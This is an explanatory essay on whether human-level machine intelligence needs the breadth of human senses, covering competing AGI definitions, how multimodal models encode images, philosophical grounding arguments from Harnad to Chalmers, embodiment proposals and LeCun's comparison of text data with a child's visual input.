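# Does human-level machine intelligence require the breadth of human senses and understanding?

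## What the claim says and what counts as human-level

Human-level machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to do what people can do with their minds. Companies and researchers more often call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and they disagree about what it covers, especially whether a machine has to see, hear and handle things to qualify. Most of the systems in the dispute are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Many now also accept pictures, video or sound. Engineers call each kind of input a modality, and a model that accepts several a multimodal model. People also have touch, smell, taste and a sense of where their limbs are, along with a working understanding of how things fall, what breaks, and what other people are likely to want.

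Some researchers conclude that machines will not reach human-level intelligence until they have something close to the breadth of human senses and understanding. This is the requirement claim, and their opinion includes two others. The present-gap claim is that current systems take in narrow sensory information and interpret it poorly. The difficulty claim is that general understanding of the world is a much harder problem than it appears.

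### How the claims come apart

None of the three claims implies another. If human-level intelligence needs broad senses, and engineers can supply them with cameras, microphones, pressure sensors and enough training data, then the requirement claim is true and the difficulty claim is false. The present-gap claim stays true only until engineers do that work. If today's systems see badly but human-level intelligence doesn't depend on seeing well, then the present-gap claim is true and the requirement claim is false, at least for vision. The difficulty claim can also be true alone. A machine might follow a film as well as any viewer yet not understand why people keep promises to the dead. Understanding would then be hard for reasons that better senses would not fix.

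The claims also call for different evidence. Tests of current models bear on the present-gap claim, but their results go out of date with each release. The difficulty claim is partly about how hard the problem appears to people, so the record of past forecasts is relevant. The requirement claim covers every possible machine, including those that nobody has built, so low test scores can't prove it, but a single machine that reached human level without broad senses would refute it.

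### Who makes them

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, defend a strong form of the requirement claim, that AGI needs a body, real or simulated, through which it senses and acts. They argue that the application people most want from AGI is a general-purpose robot, which needs bodily skill. They also argue that a system cannot plan a feasible route through a building unless it understands what makes a route feasible, including headroom and how much weight the floor can bear. Finally, they argue that because there is no accepted test for AGI, recognition will depend on what convinces experts, and they expect most experts to remain unconvinced until a robot has coped with the uncontrolled world for a long time.

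Of these, only the planning argument is about what intelligence needs. The robot argument starts from a goal that already includes a body, and the experts' reluctance could turn out to be mistaken. Even the planning argument shows only that a planner needs to know about headroom, which it might learn from a building code.

The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, has published several researchers' views on what AI lacks. One of them makes the related case that multiple modalities of sensing are "essential", because people learn about the world through different senses, such as vision and touch, and training on text or images alone misses some of the resulting understanding.

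Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, holds a narrower version of the claim. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that AI needs systems that learn world models from sensory input. A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the system's own actions. His example of the input was video, from which a system might learn intuitive physics, and he based part of his case on a calculation of how much data reaches a child's eyes. His view requires rich sensory input but not obviously many senses or a body, so someone could accept it and still think a machine can do without touch and smell. Tan and Jaiswal themselves remark that LeCun's work on world models barely addresses embodiment.

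Scienceline (2026) cites two researchers in support of the present-gap claim. David Krueger, an AI researcher, says that current systems cannot navigate the real world and lose coherence over long stretches of work. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes Tesla drivers whose cars kept braking at one spot on a highway, where a billboard showed a police officer holding up a stop sign. Presumably the camera delivered a good image, so the fault lay in interpretation, and the software lacked the understanding that an advertisement does not direct traffic. This is one anecdote about driving software rather than a general-purpose model, and it cannot show how common such errors are. It does separate the two halves of the present-gap claim, senses and understanding, since adding another sense would not obviously have helped.

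Mitchell is also the best-known recent defender of the difficulty claim. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argues that common sense will require infants' basic knowledge of space, time, causality, objects and living agents, as well as the ability to form abstractions and draw analogies. She adds that nobody yet knew how to put these into a machine, though that statement is now five years old, a long time in this field. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises her explanation of why people expect otherwise. They assume that chess is hard and perception is easy because that is how the two feel to humans. Moravec's paradox is the observation that the reverse tends to hold for machines. Her list consists mostly of concepts and ways of reasoning, perhaps innate ones, so the difficulty she describes might remain however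 much sensors improve.

*Keep the Future Human*, a policy essay by a writer who takes the dangers of AGI seriously, directly rejects the difficulty claim as it applies to the senses. It holds that training on several modalities appears to "just work" and improves with scale. It grants that real-time video is difficult, but points to the rapid progress of self-driving systems.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of AI researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, thought scaling up existing systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This does not show how many of them support the requirement claim, since a researcher can doubt scaling for other reasons, such as poor memory, unreliable reasoning or the cost of computing. Over 60 per cent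 also thought that symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and facts, would be an important part of any system that approaches human-like reasoning, and those methods have nothing to do with the senses.

### The definition decides part of the answer

People can agree on almost everything current AI systems do and still disagree about whether they have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had already been achieved, while recent research papers concluded that it had not. Four academics at the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Virginia reached the same conclusion as Huang in a commentary for *Nature*. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that existing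 systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards once one removes confusions and human-centred bias. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sorts the competing definitions into families and finds that the systems researchers evaluated in 2025 fail under the one based on human psychological testing.

The goal has also narrowed over the years. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term AGI to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 wanted systems usable in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Read plainly, that includes work in mines, kitchens and operating theatres. Later, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer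 with an internet connection. Computer work uses sight constantly and hearing often, but it doesn't use smell or taste, and it uses touch only for the keyboard. Under OpenAI's charter, systems must outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which could leave out much manual labour.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", from 2023, grades systems by how capable and how general they are. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, summarises the scale as running from "Emerging", level with an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", ahead of every skilled person, on non-physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, gives its panel a similarly limited but more demanding definition, under which AI must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under either definition, sight matters when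 a task involves looking at something, as a radiologist's work does, but a plasterer's sense of touch is excluded because plastering is physical work.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, explicitly include vision and hearing. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they base their scale on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The scale has ten domains worth 10 per cent each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent in total, with no points for vision or hearing. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent, with 4 of the 10 points for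 vision and 6 of the 10 for hearing.

A text-only model could score at most 80 per cent on this scale, and its real ceiling is lower because the memory domains include recalling pictures and sounds. The requirement claim is therefore true for sight and hearing but false for touch, and both results follow from the scale's design rather than from an experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out tactile sensing and motor skill because they want to test the mind, and they consider those two to be properties of the body.

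The choice of senses in *A Definition of AGI* is open to question. An appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad human abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. Five of the 16 are sensory or close to it: visual, auditory, olfactory, tactile and kinesthetic (the position and movement of one's own body). Taste is not on the list. Of these five, the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* keep only the visual and auditory. The theory behind the scale treats touch and smell as mental abilities, so dropping them was a decision about scope.

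GPT-5 fell 43 points short of this particular goal. Vision and hearing together account for 10 of those points, and long-term memory storage, where it scored zero, accounts for another 10. Most of the shortfall was outside the senses, at least for this model, which several newer generations have since replaced.

Totals like these hide large differences between abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks the GPT-5 scores into their parts. In vision, the model earned half marks for perception, two thirds for generating images, and zero for visual reasoning and for spatial scanning, which is searching a crowded scene. In hearing, it earned full marks for transcribing speech, two thirds for its own synthetic voice, and zero for telling phonemes apart, rhythm and music. An ordinary weighted average of the vision results gives about 40 per cent. A geometric mean, which multiplies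 the parts together so that one near-zero score pulls down the whole result, gives about 1 per cent. Choosing an average implicitly decides whether perfect transcription can make up for being unable to follow a beat, which is a question about the goal.

DeepMind's newer framework, by Burnell and colleagues, names ten faculties, including perception. It would compare a system with a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on each faculty, without combining the results into a single score. It defines perception as extracting and processing sensory information from the environment, which is broad enough to cover any sense, and it puts motor movements under "generation", along with speech and text. Only results count, so a machine that matched people on perception tasks by unfamiliar means would pass. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a serious weakness in any one faculty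 would leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do.

The broadest definitions come from forecasting. The group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers on when unaided machines will accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which includes tasks like tasting a sauce and feeling for a lump. Metaculus, a forecasting website, sets four tests for its "first general AI system": a long conversation with hostile judges, which may include images and sound; a broad knowledge exam; a programming exam; and the assembly of a complicated model car by a robot. The assembly test may require touch, depending on whether the robot can build the car without it.

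| Definition | What the machine has to match | Senses it brings in | Senses it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Levels of AGI" | Adults at non-physical tasks | Sight and hearing, where a task uses them | Touch, smell, taste and body sense, for the most part |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Top professionals in mainly non-physical occupations | Sight and hearing, where the job uses them | Touch, smell, taste and body sense, for the most part |
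| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult in ten domains | Sight and hearing, at 10 per cent each | Touch, smell, taste, body sense |
| Burnell and colleagues | A sample of adults in ten faculties | "Sensory information", with no list of senses in the definition | None by its wording |
| AI Impacts | Human workers at every task | Any sense that a task calls for | None |
| Metaculus | Four fixed tests | Sight, hearing, perhaps touch | Smell and taste |

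Tan and Jaiswal anticipate the reply that AGI could be defined as high-level learning, planning and reasoning, with the rest left to robotics. They answer that the same reasoning would allow vision and language to be left out too, and that decades of older AI research showed that such abstractions omit the hard parts. This is a fair warning about research strategy, but it doesn't require a definition of AGI to include a sense of smell. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) instead treats perception and motor ability as separate from intelligence. It mentions the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that intelligence requires a body, but sets his objection aside by assuming that AI agents have whatever perception and motor abilities they need. This doesn't refute Dreyfus, because it assumes that the agents already have the body he said intelligence requires.

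A sense can be "required" in two ways. It can be part of the definition of human-level intelligence, as sight is for Hendrycks and colleagues, which makes the requirement claim true by stipulation and not very interesting. Or a system may need the sense to acquire other abilities that the definition would count anyway, such as reasoning about objects. LeCun's claim about video is of this second, causal kind, which is the only kind that evidence can support or refute.

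### A quarrel about the word "general"

LeCun has also disputed the definition with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, although the two agree about the machines. On a podcast, LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, The Decoder reports. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. Hassabis publicly rejected this, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite mind has to specialise somewhat, but said the human brain is general in the sense that it can in principle learn almost anything, given time, memory and data. LeCun answered that their disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

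He seems to have been right about that. At Davos in January 2026, the two men separately said that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026), and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. LeCun has since co-authored *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They take the common definition of AGI to be an AI that can do everything a human can do, ask whether humans are truly general, and find the concept flawed even in its most coherent form.

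The choice of terms still affects the claim that human-level machine intelligence requires the breadth of human senses and understanding. If human intelligence is a set of specialized abilities that evolved for a physical world, then "human-level" describes one species' particular mix of abilities, which includes its senses almost by definition. If what matters about people is that they can learn nearly anything, the senses look more like one source of data among several, and anyone who thinks they are indispensable needs a further argument.

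### How a multimodal model takes in a picture

The present-gap claim is that systems interpret sensory information poorly. Judging it requires some idea of what reaches the model. A typical multimodal model joins a language model to an image encoder, a second neural network that converts small patches of a picture into strings of numbers. The language model works on tokens, which can be these converted patches or words and parts of words from text.

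LLaVA-1.5, an open research model from 2023, is badly out of date, but its design is simple and public. Its image encoder accepts only squares of 336 by 336 pixels. A phone photograph of a street with a shop sign in the distance might be 4,032 pixels wide and 3,024 high. The software shrinks it by a factor of twelve in each direction, to 336 by 252, and pads the top and bottom with a plain colour to make a square. About 85,000 of the original 12.2 million pixels remain. Letters on the sign that were 48 pixels high are now 4 pixels high. They are probably illegible, and no later step can restore them.

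Next the software cuts the square into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total, each 14 by 14 pixels. Padding fills 144 of these, leaving 432 for the street. Each patch holds 196 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 588 numbers. Cutting destroys no information, but the patch boundaries don't follow the edges of objects. A lamp post may fall across a boundary, and the encoder then has to connect the two parts.

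The encoder compares every patch with every other and produces 1,024 numbers for each, so the numbers for the sign also include some information about the wall around it. The encoder's training determines which details survive this step. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Captions rarely mention which way a bicycle is facing or how many windows a house has, so this training does little to preserve such details. Some other designs also merge neighbouring patches to save computing, which loses more detail.

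A small connecting network then converts each patch into the format that the language model uses for words, which is 4,096 numbers per token in the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5. The language model processes the 576 picture tokens together with the user's question, such as "What is the name of the shop?" Errors can arise here even if every earlier step worked. The model's language prior, the answer that the wording alone makes likely, may outweigh faint evidence in the picture tokens. With the letters gone, the model may well produce a plausible shop name anyway.

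Newer models accept much larger images, or cut a big one into tiles and encode each tile separately, but this can take too many tokens. Feeding the whole street photograph to the same encoder at full size would take 108 tiles (12 by 9) and 62,208 tokens. Some systems instead find the region that matters in the small version, then use a cropping tool to encode that part of the original again. A full-size crop around the sign adds another 576 tokens, and the sign's letters are 48 pixels high in it.

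## Philosophical arguments about whether thought needs senses

A language model receives both a photograph and a typed question about it as lists of numbers. Long before such models existed, philosophers asked how anything inside a machine could mean a shop or a horse, rather than being a pattern that people interpret that way. Some argue that meaning, or thought itself, requires senses. If they are right, no amount of text will produce a thinking machine, and the requirement claim is partly true whatever engineers do, but only partly, because a mind might need some sense without needing anything like the human range.

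### Harnad's dictionary

Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), imagines someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each character is defined by more characters, and the learner never reaches one that means anything to them. Learning a second language this way would be very hard, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on a language they already speak and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks learning a first language this way would be impossible, and he believes a machine with only symbols is in the same position.

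His target was symbolic AI. Such a program stores symbols with arbitrary shapes and combines them by explicit rules that respond to the shapes alone. A rule might turn "all mules are sterile" and "Bess is a mule" into "Bess is sterile", and it would work just as well on nonsense words. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A purely symbolic program has access only to symbols and to rules that respond to their shapes.
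2. Relations among symbols don't settle what any of them stands for.
3. So the symbols mean something only to the people who interpret them.
4. Human thoughts have their meaning without an outside interpreter.
5. So human thinking cannot consist only of symbol manipulation.

If this argument is sound, it proves that such programs, like books, lack what Harnad calls intrinsic meaning, the kind that needs no interpreter. It doesn't prove that the programs are incompetent. Harnad builds on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules for shuffling characters, and Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's.

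The dictionary argument shows only that something other than symbols has to fix their meaning, and it takes a further premise to conclude that this must be the senses. The senses come in with Harnad's candidate solution. He proposes that a mind first keeps analog copies of what reaches its sense organs, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns to filter these copies for the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and the word "horse" becomes the name of whatever passes the filter. Other words can then be defined using words learned this way, as "foal" can be defined as a young horse.

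Two later works on dictionaries, *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) and *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), start from the point that only some words need grounding and that definitions can supply the others. For example, if a tiny dictionary defines "hot" as "not cold", "cold" as "not hot" and "scalding" as "very hot", a reader who knows only "not" and "very" can't work out any of the three, because "hot" and "cold" are defined only in terms of each other. Once she has learned "hot" from a stove, she can work out the other two. Both works assume, without arguing for it, that the first words probably come from sensory experience. Their reasoning doesn't establish how many senses the base vocabulary needs, so even if Harnad's remedy is right, it supports the need for some contact with the world but leaves open how broad that contact must be.

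Searle's own argument is weaker support than it may seem for the claim that human-level machine intelligence requires human senses. When critics suggested putting the room inside a robot with cameras and microphones, he answered that these would supply "just more Chinese", as *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) recounts. If he is right, senses don't help a computer at all, and anyone who expects machines to reach human level through broader senses must reject his argument.

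### The octopus and the limits of language

Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he thought they might learn the sensory features his theory needed. Language models are neural networks, so his argument, taken literally, doesn't apply to them, but a network trained only on text lacks the sensory input he wanted networks to learn from. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller restated the problem for language models in 2020 with a story that Lyre (2024) retells in *Understanding AI*. Two people on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows nothing of life on the surface taps the cable and learns to predict what each will say, perhaps well enough to impersonate one of them. Bender and Koller claim that the octopus will never grasp what the words mean.

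Bender and Koller argue that a language model can't learn meaning from text because its training data contain only form, the marks and their patterns. They define meaning as a link between form and something outside language, which nobody can learn from form alone. They also predict that a system with only form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". This prediction is about competence, and it can be false even if the claim about meaning is true. An octopus that fooled the islanders for ever would refute the prediction without showing that it knew what a coconut was. The prediction is also hard to check unless someone names the test in advance, since a critic can always say that a test a model has passed wasn't sensitive enough.

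The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argued in a 2022 essay that a language model's common sense is "skin deep". In the passage quoted in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024), they reason that a model has neither a body nor a lasting world to be aware of, so whatever it knows comes from words and leads only to other words. Their conclusion follows only if people leave a good deal of common sense out of what they write. If they do, the argument proves that the model's competence is shallow, but not that it lacks meaning or understanding, and shallow common sense should show up as mistakes.

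### Chalmers's pure thinker

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, finds a common argument behind these views, which is that language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. He argues against the premise that thought requires senses, which he defines as the claim that, necessarily, anything that thinks at a given time was able to sense at that time or earlier. This can be a claim about people or about every possible thinker, and only the broader claim applies to machines. Aristotle and Aquinas, whom philosophers often cite in support of the premise, accepted it for people but thought that angels could think without senses.

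Chalmers then describes a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created fully formed and floating in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm that he exists. The floating man has senses that he isn't using. Chalmers goes further and imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

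This description contains no obvious contradiction. Chalmers's principle is that what seems conceivable is possible unless something defeats the inference, so he considers three possible defeaters: that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations, that all thoughts depend on relations to the thinker's surroundings, and that all thinking consists partly of bodily processes. He finds each claim plausible when "all" is weakened to "some", since the concept of red, for example, may well consist partly of something visual, but the weaker claims are compatible with the pure thinker. The strong claims would rule the pure thinker out, but they would have to hold even for the concept of two, and the evidence for that is poor. Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who holds the strong view of concepts in people, allows that an AI system might have concepts with no sensory basis.

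Another possible defeater is that thinking has a hidden essence. Scientists might discover that all human thinking involves some state that requires sensing, and conclude that a system without that state isn't thinking, however well it reasons. Chalmers calls what such a system does "schminking" and replies that it would be as good as thinking for most purposes.

The weak point in Chalmers's argument is the step from conceivable to possible. People can imagine a program that determines whether any other program will ever stop, but Alan Turing proved that no such program can exist. Chalmers's principle allows for this, because a proof of impossibility would be a defeater, but his case relies on nobody having found one. He says his arguments are far from conclusive. They also show at most that a pure thinker could exist, and don't explain how to train one.

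### What it could and could not think about

By his account, a pure thinker could have the concepts of logic and arithmetic, of itself and of thinking, and of cause, law, property and truth. It could use these to think about an outside world, such as that something other than itself causes its thoughts, or that certain quantities obey certain laws. It couldn't fully grasp the concepts of red, painful or loud. It would have only a theoretical idea of walking or dancing, and it wouldn't know how to ride a bicycle. Space is a hard case because a pure thinker could have the mathematics of space but probably not the concept that comes from seeing and moving through it. It also couldn't have the concepts of Barack Obama or water, because those seem to need a connection to the man and the substance.

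Language models have more to work with than a pure thinker without input, because they receive text. Chalmers therefore also considers a pure thinker that can read and write, and he argues that it could acquire the concept of Obama from sentences about Obama, as most people have. Whether such a thinker lacks senses depends on the definition of a sense. If any input from outside counts, then a text-only model already has a sense, and the first premise of the common argument is also false. Chalmers concludes that lacking senses beyond text is not by itself a reason to deny that language models think. He doesn't conclude that they do think, and he sets aside objections based on consciousness, biology and their lack of intentions.

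Chalmers concedes that a thinker that can only read and write would still only partly understand sensory and bodily concepts. He compares it to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who has learned everything physics says about colour while living in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" knowledgeably, but she doesn't know what red looks like. His contribution to a public debate, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (Chalmers, 2023), accordingly argues that models need sensory grounding for some sorts of understanding, but not to perform well enough on cognitive tasks.

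This concession supports the requirement claim more if partial understanding makes performance worse. Chalmers thinks an ideally rational Mary could answer many questions about redness without leaving the room, and he finds it unclear whether leaving would let her answer any new ones. He grants that an ordinary human Mary, once outside, might be able to answer questions about colour that she had found difficult before. Existing models are not ideal reasoners, so they may be more like the ordinary Mary. Chalmers also argues that if someone wrote out a model's image data as text and gave it to an equally powerful text-only model, there would be no obvious reason for the text-only model to do worse on questions in words. This seems right, but it assumes that both models get the same information, and ordinary prose leaves out most of what a camera records.

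### Does text already connect to the world?

Bender and Koller say that form alone cannot yield meaning. Chalmers (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Think?*, grants that text doesn't logically determine its meaning, but replies that it can still be good evidence for it, just as experience is evidence for an outside world without guaranteeing one. His example is questions and answers about the New York subway. Suppose some text gives Ash as two stops north of Birch, and Birch as three stops north of Cedar, on one line. A model can predict the answer to "How far is Cedar from Ash?" by representing the stations in order and counting five stops. Given enough such text, it can build something like the map. Chalmers adds that models have learned to translate between human languages from separate text in each, without paired translations.

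The pattern of stops in such a map could also describe the floors of a building with a slow lift. More text would rule out the lift, but a second railway with the same layout would fit the map equally well, however detailed the map became. So if the model's internal map is a map of New York's subway, something other than its structure must make it one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that causal history can connect a language model's representations to the world. They distinguish five things that researchers mean by grounding: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They argue that the relevant kind is referential grounding, a representation's connection to the thing it is about. In their view, some language models have it because they stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world, particularly after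 reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. They also argue that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model that learns to match pictures with captions learns which image files go with which strings of text, which is another statistical pattern that may or may not be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that any model understands what it produces.

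Harnad's argument already counters the simplest form of this view, on which text connects to the world just because people who live there wrote it. Such people also wrote books, which were his example of meaning that isn't intrinsic. Human feedback partly answers this objection. When a rater marks down an answer for naming the wrong capital, the model's internal states come to depend, indirectly, on which city is the capital. An editor's corrections do something similar for a manuscript, but unlike a model, a manuscript can't use the corrected fact to answer a new question. So the case for intrinsic meaning may be stronger for a model than for a book.

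Harnad also wants a system to be able to pick out the things its words stand for, and a text-only model can't tell a horse from a mule in a field. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean elms when they say "elm" because they rely on others who can tell the difference. However, they can apply many more words themselves by looking and touching, while a text-only model relies on others for every word. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a system that relies on others this completely can still mean anything by its words, and neither has a conclusive argument.

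Lyre doubts that the question has a yes-or-no answer. He treats grounding as a matter of degree and says language models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding. He therefore says they understand language in an elementary sense. His strongest evidence is that they develop world models, which experiments would have to confirm.

### When extra modalities are not enough

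Many language models now accept images, so arguments about text-only systems apply to fewer of them than they once did. In the essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, then a doctoral student in computer science, takes the more demanding position that such inputs don't help enough without a body. His argument rests partly on how he defines AGI. He requires it to solve problems that arise in physical reality, such as repairing a car or untying a knot, so a system with no means of acting fails by definition.

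Spiegel also argues that no system of symbols can fully represent problems such as sweeping. People can play the board game Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. This shows that sweeping requires physical action, but not that symbols can't represent the knowledge involved, since a floor-sweeping robot works by computing with numbers from its sensors. The argument still needs the claim that human descriptions leave out something those numbers include. Spiegel does say that sweeping needs a conception of the world beyond what people can put into words.

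He also explains how text-only models cope without such a conception. A person rejects the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because she knows how big fridges are. A model could reject it by learning a narrow rule about which nouns can stand on either side of "is in", and with enough text it could learn a vast number of such rules. These rules would make the model appear to understand sentences that it doesn't. One way to distinguish such rules from understanding is to tell a model that a "blicket" is the size of a bus and ask whether a blicket fits in an apple. Rules about familiar nouns don't cover the new word, but even a rough representation of size would let the model answer.

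Spiegel objects to how engineers assemble multimodal models. Early methods trained a network to give a picture and its caption nearly the same internal code, although a picture can have many good captions and an instruction can be carried out well in many ways. Newer methods are looser, but he says they still put words and pictures into a shared code and leave separate decoders to fill in the details, which scatters the meaning and perhaps makes it inconsistent. He would prefer a single perception system for images, text and video, and a single action system for writing and moving. That design would still take in several modalities, and he predicts failure only in the near term.

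### Internal bodily states

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* that even a robot body would leave out part of embodiment. They distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, "the persistent modeling of an agent's own internal state". In animals, the internal part includes sensing hunger or heat and keeping the body within safe limits. They say this information differs in kind from what the eyes supply. An animal can tolerate enormous changes in the scene it sees but not in its blood sugar, so signals from inside the body matter to it in a way that another camera could not reproduce.

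Kadambi and colleagues argued in *Neuron* in April 2026 that AI models need an equivalent of the human body to generalise at a human level and behave cooperatively, as *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026) reports. People learn to understand requests, actions and one another through a body that they feel from within. When a dinner guest asks "Where is the salt?", for example, the listener draws on a sense of where her own hand is, what passing a salt shaker involves and why the guest is asking. Current models have no equivalent of such a body. If the argument is sound, it shows that they lack competence, especially in dealing with people.

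Kadambi and colleagues offer thin evidence. When they showed models about a dozen dots marking the joints of a human figure, one model took the dots for a constellation, and even better models failed when the picture was turned by 20 degrees. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body.'* says people pass because of a lifetime of bodily experience, but it also says that newborns pass, and they have had very little. Newer models did much better on the upright figure without having a body, and Kadambi and colleagues expect further training and better designs to improve results. They also cite work in which simple simulated agents helped one another only when their internal states affected each other, but there may be other ways to make such agents helpful.

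Proponents of internal embodiment propose tests in which a model has a simulated energy level or temperature and must sometimes interrupt its assigned task to rest or look for food. But a program could pass by tracking a few variables. According to UCLA Health, the internal signals wouldn't have to copy human biology and could track uncertainty, processing load and confidence. If a running estimate of confidence is enough, internal embodiment needs no body in the ordinary sense, and the proposal gives little support to the claim that machines need the breadth of human senses.

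### How people came to think

Much of the case for embodiment is an inference from how people came to think to what any thinker needs. Chalmers accepts the premise about people. He knows of no person who has lacked every sense, including the bodily ones, from birth, and he thinks such a person would very likely never develop thought. But this concerns how human brains develop, and it doesn't rule out other ways to develop thought. *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, which defends a graded form of embodiment, makes a compatible claim. It ties human language to each child's own experience, but grants that having no body is in some ways an advantage for a language model, which can train on text much faster than it could learn by acting.

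The human case is still some evidence that thought needs senses, because people are the only undisputed example of human-level intelligence. But one example is a poor guide to which features matter. Every human thinker has had a liver as well as senses, so a feature they all share need not be a requirement. The senses are a better candidate because there are theories of what they contribute to concepts, but in the best-supported theories, as Chalmers reads them, they contribute to only some concepts.

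Language models also complicate the comparison, because they learn from text written by people who could see and touch. Chalmers calls this an indirect sort of sensory grounding. The text would not exist if nothing had ever sensed anything. So human-level intelligence may depend on somebody's senses without the machine needing its own.

### What argument can settle

A lack of senses entails a lack of thought only if one assumes a strong theory of concepts that few philosophers accept. Adding a camera doesn't guarantee meaning either, on Searle's view or on Coelho Mollo and Millière's. The dispute can also become verbal. Chalmers separates behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands. He thinks that current models may do the first without the second, and that someone who goes on to ask whether they *really* understand is at some point asking how to use the word "understand".

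The claims about competence, by contrast, matter most to whether a machine can do what people can do with their minds. Experiments can test how much of the world's structure a model can recover from text, and whether partial understanding of colour or space leads to mistakes. Studies of what blind people know about colour are also relevant, since blind people are closer to Mary's situation than any machine is. Giving a model pictures does not guarantee that it connects them to words as people do. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* treats how, and how much, these models combine their modalities as largely unknown.

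## How much information the senses supply

Yann LeCun argues that text supplies too little information for human-level intelligence, comparing what a language model reads with what a young child sees. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he repeated the comparison in Paris in July 2026. According to Brown University (2026), he wants AI systems to learn from video, images, audio and scientific data. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that aims to build such systems.

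### LeCun's calculation

A Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), gives Yann LeCun's figures from an interview clip. Developers train a typical large language model on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At 3 bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours (57.6 million seconds), or 11 hours a day. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, they have sent the brain 115 terabytes in that time, about as much data as the model gets from its training text.

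Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes LeCun's conclusion that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text". In this version of his argument, he said the optic nerve carries 1 megabyte a second and a person would need 400,000 years to read a large language model's training text.

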